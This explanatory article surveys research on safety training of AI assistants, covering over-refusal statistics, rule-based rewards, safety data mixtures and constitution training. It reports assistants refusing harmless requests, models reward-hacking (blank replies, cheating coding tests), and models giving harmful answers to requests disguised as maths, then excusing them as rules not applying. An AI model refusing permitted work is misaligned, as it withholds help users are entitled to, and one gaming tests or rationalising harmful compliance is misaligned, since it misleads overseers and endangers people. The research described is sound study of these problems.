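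Mistaken refusals, however, increased with the amount of safety data. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted the mistaken ones. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, they rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 boundary prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", they rose from 15% to 27%. The average helpfulness score did not reflect this increase because the helpfulness test set had so few boundary prompts.

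One of Meta's examples shows how the safety model can encourage such refusals. The user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The assistant trained without safety data wrongly described a spicy Thai dish, and its reply received a safety score of 0.53. The assistant trained with all the safety data told the user that sexual activity with a pan was inappropriate, and its reply scored 0.92. If Meta had tagged this prompt as risky, which is plausible given the wording, the combined rule would have rewarded the misreading.

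### Written rules and a grader

Mu and colleagues kept the helpful-only reward model and added a second reward based on written rules, a method they call Rule-Based Rewards. They first wrote a policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which assigns each kind of request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, for people at risk of self-harm, also acknowledges how the user feels. The third response is to comply, for boundary requests such as classifying a hateful sentence.

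The team broke these responses down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model called the grader reads the prompt and the reply and gives the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

total(p, c) = helpful-only score(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

where p is the prompt, c is the reply, each φ is a probability from the grader and each w is a weight. Some of the φ terms combine several propositions into a class, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". There are 20 terms for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

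To set the weights, the team needed ranked replies, and a language model wrote them. For a request that the assistant should refuse, it wrote a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the disallowed content. For every pair in which reply a should rank above reply b, the penalty is

max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a))

Suppose the helpful-only model scores a harmful answer 2.0 and a perfect refusal 1.5. With all the weights at zero, the penalty is 1.5. If the "contains disallowed content" term gets a weight of −2, the harmful answer's total falls to 0. The refusal now leads by 1.5, which is more than the required margin of 1, so the penalty is zero.

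Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough for a low error rate. People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions.

The comparison used three large assistants. Team members judged the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them, and an automated measure scored the WildChat prompts.

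| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 | WildChat replies without disallowed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a low value in either one lowers it. The assistant trained with written rules had the highest F1 and refused 3% of safe requests, compared with 15% for the assistant trained on human safety data.

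The same measure ranks the helpful-only assistant above the one trained on human safety data, which is a reason to be cautious about the measure. The first column appears to cover all 353 prompts, and an assistant should answer 283 of them. About 22 of the helpful-only assistant's replies had disallowed content. If they all came from the 70 requests it should have refused, it failed on nearly a third of them, close to its 31% failure rate on WildChat.

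The rules also corrected reward models that were too cautious. In medium-sized assistants, adding them to the reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data cut over-refusals by about 10 points and made the assistant safer.

### What the rules still depend on

Written rules removed the need for thousands of human-labelled safety pairs, but the assistant still needed training on suitable prompts. The team used an automated moderation model to find about 6,700 safety-related conversations for the RLHF stage. The set would have missed any kind of harm that this model didn't detect, and the policy covered only four areas.

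The mix of prompts affected the results, as it had for Anthropic. Using more of the safety prompts made the assistant safer but slightly increased over-refusal. Changing the ratio of requests it should refuse to requests it should answer reduced either unsafe answers or over-refusal while increasing the other. The assistant's soft refusals were poor at first, when it was trained on about a quarter as many self-harm prompts as safe ones. They improved, without making other safety behaviour worse, when the team added enough self-harm prompts to make the two numbers about equal.

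An automated system sorted prompts into the three response types to match each one with the right rules. Human labels agreed with 85% of its "comply" decisions. At that rate, people would have chosen a different response type for roughly 430 of the 2,855 training prompts sorted as "comply". On those prompts, the rules may have rewarded the assistant for answering a request it should have refused.

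The grader has to judge the propositions correctly, and its accuracy depended heavily on its size. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of them correctly. A grader built with about 0.5% as much computing power scored 74.8%, and the smallest scored 43.8%, which is worse than flipping a coin. Assistants trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. The grader got its ability from pretraining and instruction training, so the knowledge in the starting language model still matters a great deal.

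A developer can at least find and repair a faulty rule quickly. Changing the grader's instructions takes effect on all the data at once, whereas fixing a bad instruction to annotators may mean discarding their labels and collecting new ones. Rules are less useful where nobody can write down what makes a reply good, as with an essay, so the team kept the helpful-only reward model for general quality.

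### More safety data, and harmless prompts alongside it

*Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that filling a gap in safety training with as much safety data as possible tends to make an assistant "over safe" and not truly safe. The paper's example contrasts acetaminophen, a common painkiller, with acetomorphine, another name for heroin. An assistant that understood the difference could discuss the first freely and be careful with the second.

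The team, mostly from Alibaba, mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 judged safe on 10,000 difficult prompts from the company's search app, and an average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Starting model | Safety training | Safe replies | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 53.8% | 67.3% |
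| Llama 3 8B | DPO, 20,000 examples | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO, 60,000 examples | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | New method, 14,000 examples | 90.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | None added | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | DPO, 20,000 examples | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | DPO, 60,000 examples | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | New method, 14,000 examples | 90.8% | 80.4% |

Tripling the safety data still made the assistants safer, but it lowered their test scores by seven or eight points. The team calls the test average "helpfulness", although it doesn't measure refusals. Over-refusal may have caused some of the drop, since a refused exam question counts as wrong, but the assistants may also have lost some ability.

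The loss appeared when safety data made up 19% of the mixture, and there was almost none at 7%. Meta used at most about 10% safety data, and its helpfulness scores held steady. The measures differ too much to set a safe limit, but the share of safety data seems to matter more than the amount.

The amount of safety data needed also depended on the type of prompt. On prompts with a malicious aim but no openly dangerous content, 3,000 examples brought most of the benefit. On prompts that contained dangerous facts or terms, safety kept improving as the team added up to 100,000 examples. Tan and colleagues think the assistant didn't know that some of the terms were dangerous. Preference pairs are unlikely to teach it every such term. When they let it look up information and check its own answer in one test, its safety score on these prompts rose from 72.9% to 90.1%.

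The new method used 10,000 examples with dangerous facts, 3,000 with malicious aims and 1,000 with both. It also changed the training algorithm to learn only from selected parts of each reply. The improvement over ordinary DPO therefore can't be credited to the choice of prompts alone.

A smaller experiment shows the effect of hostile prompts alone more directly. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason before answering. On harmful prompts, the reward came from a moderation system that scores each reply from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm. A reply received the full reward of 1 if its highest score was below 0.1, and 1 minus its highest score otherwise.

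A refusal gets the full reward under this formula, but so does a blank reply, or "Cocktails are sweet" in answer to a question about Molotov cocktails. When the team trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum. The model's replies became very short, its reasoning deteriorated, and it refused harmless requests too. The scorer was correct on the training prompts, since every reply to them was safe. The problem was that the training set had no harmless prompts, as in the harmful-only row of the worked example.

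The team then mixed in ordinary requests from UltraFeedback, scored by a general reward model. It also added boundary prompts, which it calls ambiguous, from a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. In five mixtures containing 10% to 90% harmful prompts, a higher share of them made the model safer against four types of attack but more likely to refuse XSTest's safe prompts. Adding the boundary prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe. XSTest wasn't in the training data, so the model hadn't just memorised the test.

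Kim and colleagues also used the general reward model on the harmful prompts, which gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusals but over a narrower range. The choice of scorer seems to have mattered less here than whether the mixture included harmless prompts.

### Constitutions and LLM judges in 2026

By 2026, developers often described the behaviour they wanted in a long document, called a constitution or a model specification. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a constitution to train gpt-oss-20b, an openly released OpenAI model. They first trained it on synthetic documents about the constitution. Next, they had the model write answers with the constitution in its context, and trained it to give those answers without the constitution. In the last stage, an LLM judge set the reward for each new answer by comparing it with the constitution.

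That last stage uses no reward model trained on preference pairs. The judge applies the rules directly, so a new kind of prompt needs no labelled comparisons, as with Rule-Based Rewards. Here, though, the judge has to apply a whole document at once. In 2024, Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate at answering narrow yes-or-no questions than at grading against a long policy, though the judges of 2026 are much stronger.

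This is a research version of the method, and laboratories publish less about how they train their commercial models. For example, Kim and colleagues noted in 2025 that details were undisclosed for a proprietary method that teaches models to reason about written safety guidelines.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models on cases very similar to those in a misbehaviour test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas generalised much better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. A developer who fills a gap in the training data with prompts copied from a benchmark may therefore raise the benchmark score without much improving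 the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### A reward that is wrong on one kind of prompt

Khursheed and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward is badly wrong on one kind of prompt. They rewrote harmful requests as maths problems and used a judge that rewarded full, helpful answers to them. The same judge scored ordinary requests, while the model was penalised for complying with harmful requests in plain form. This roughly matches an assistant whose reward model was trained on ordinary hostile requests but not disguised ones, and judges the disguised ones only on helpfulness.

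They then tested the model on new harmful requests, also rewritten as maths. The share of seriously harmful replies rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The odds rose about 52-fold, which corresponds to a value of about 4 for β times the reward gap in the formula given earlier.

Harmful replies became somewhat more common when requests were rewritten as code, but barely increased for plain requests or requests presented as a story. The penalty on plain requests during training probably helps explain this. A developer who tested the assistant only on plainly worded requests would have noticed almost no increase.

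Models that had first trained on the constitution resisted for longer. They gave harmful replies to 60% of the disguised requests after 60 steps, but after 120 steps their rate was almost as high as the ordinary model's. In another version, the constitution judge set the reward on some of the other prompts throughout. The rate still reached 65% after 120 steps, so correct rewards on those prompts slowed the damage but didn't prevent it.

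The constitution-trained models also justified 92% of their harmful replies by reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The ordinary model did so in 34% of its harmful replies. Even after reminders of their rules, the constitution-trained models gave harmful replies at a rate far above its earlier level.

A second experiment used a more ordinary reward error. The models were trained on coding tasks whose automatic tests they could pass by cheating, so the reward was wrong whenever they cheated. On new tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the ordinary model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat as well. On short written tasks, which were very unlike the training tasks, the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the ordinary model. Rewarding them during the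 same training for following the constitution on other prompts didn't reduce their cheating on code.
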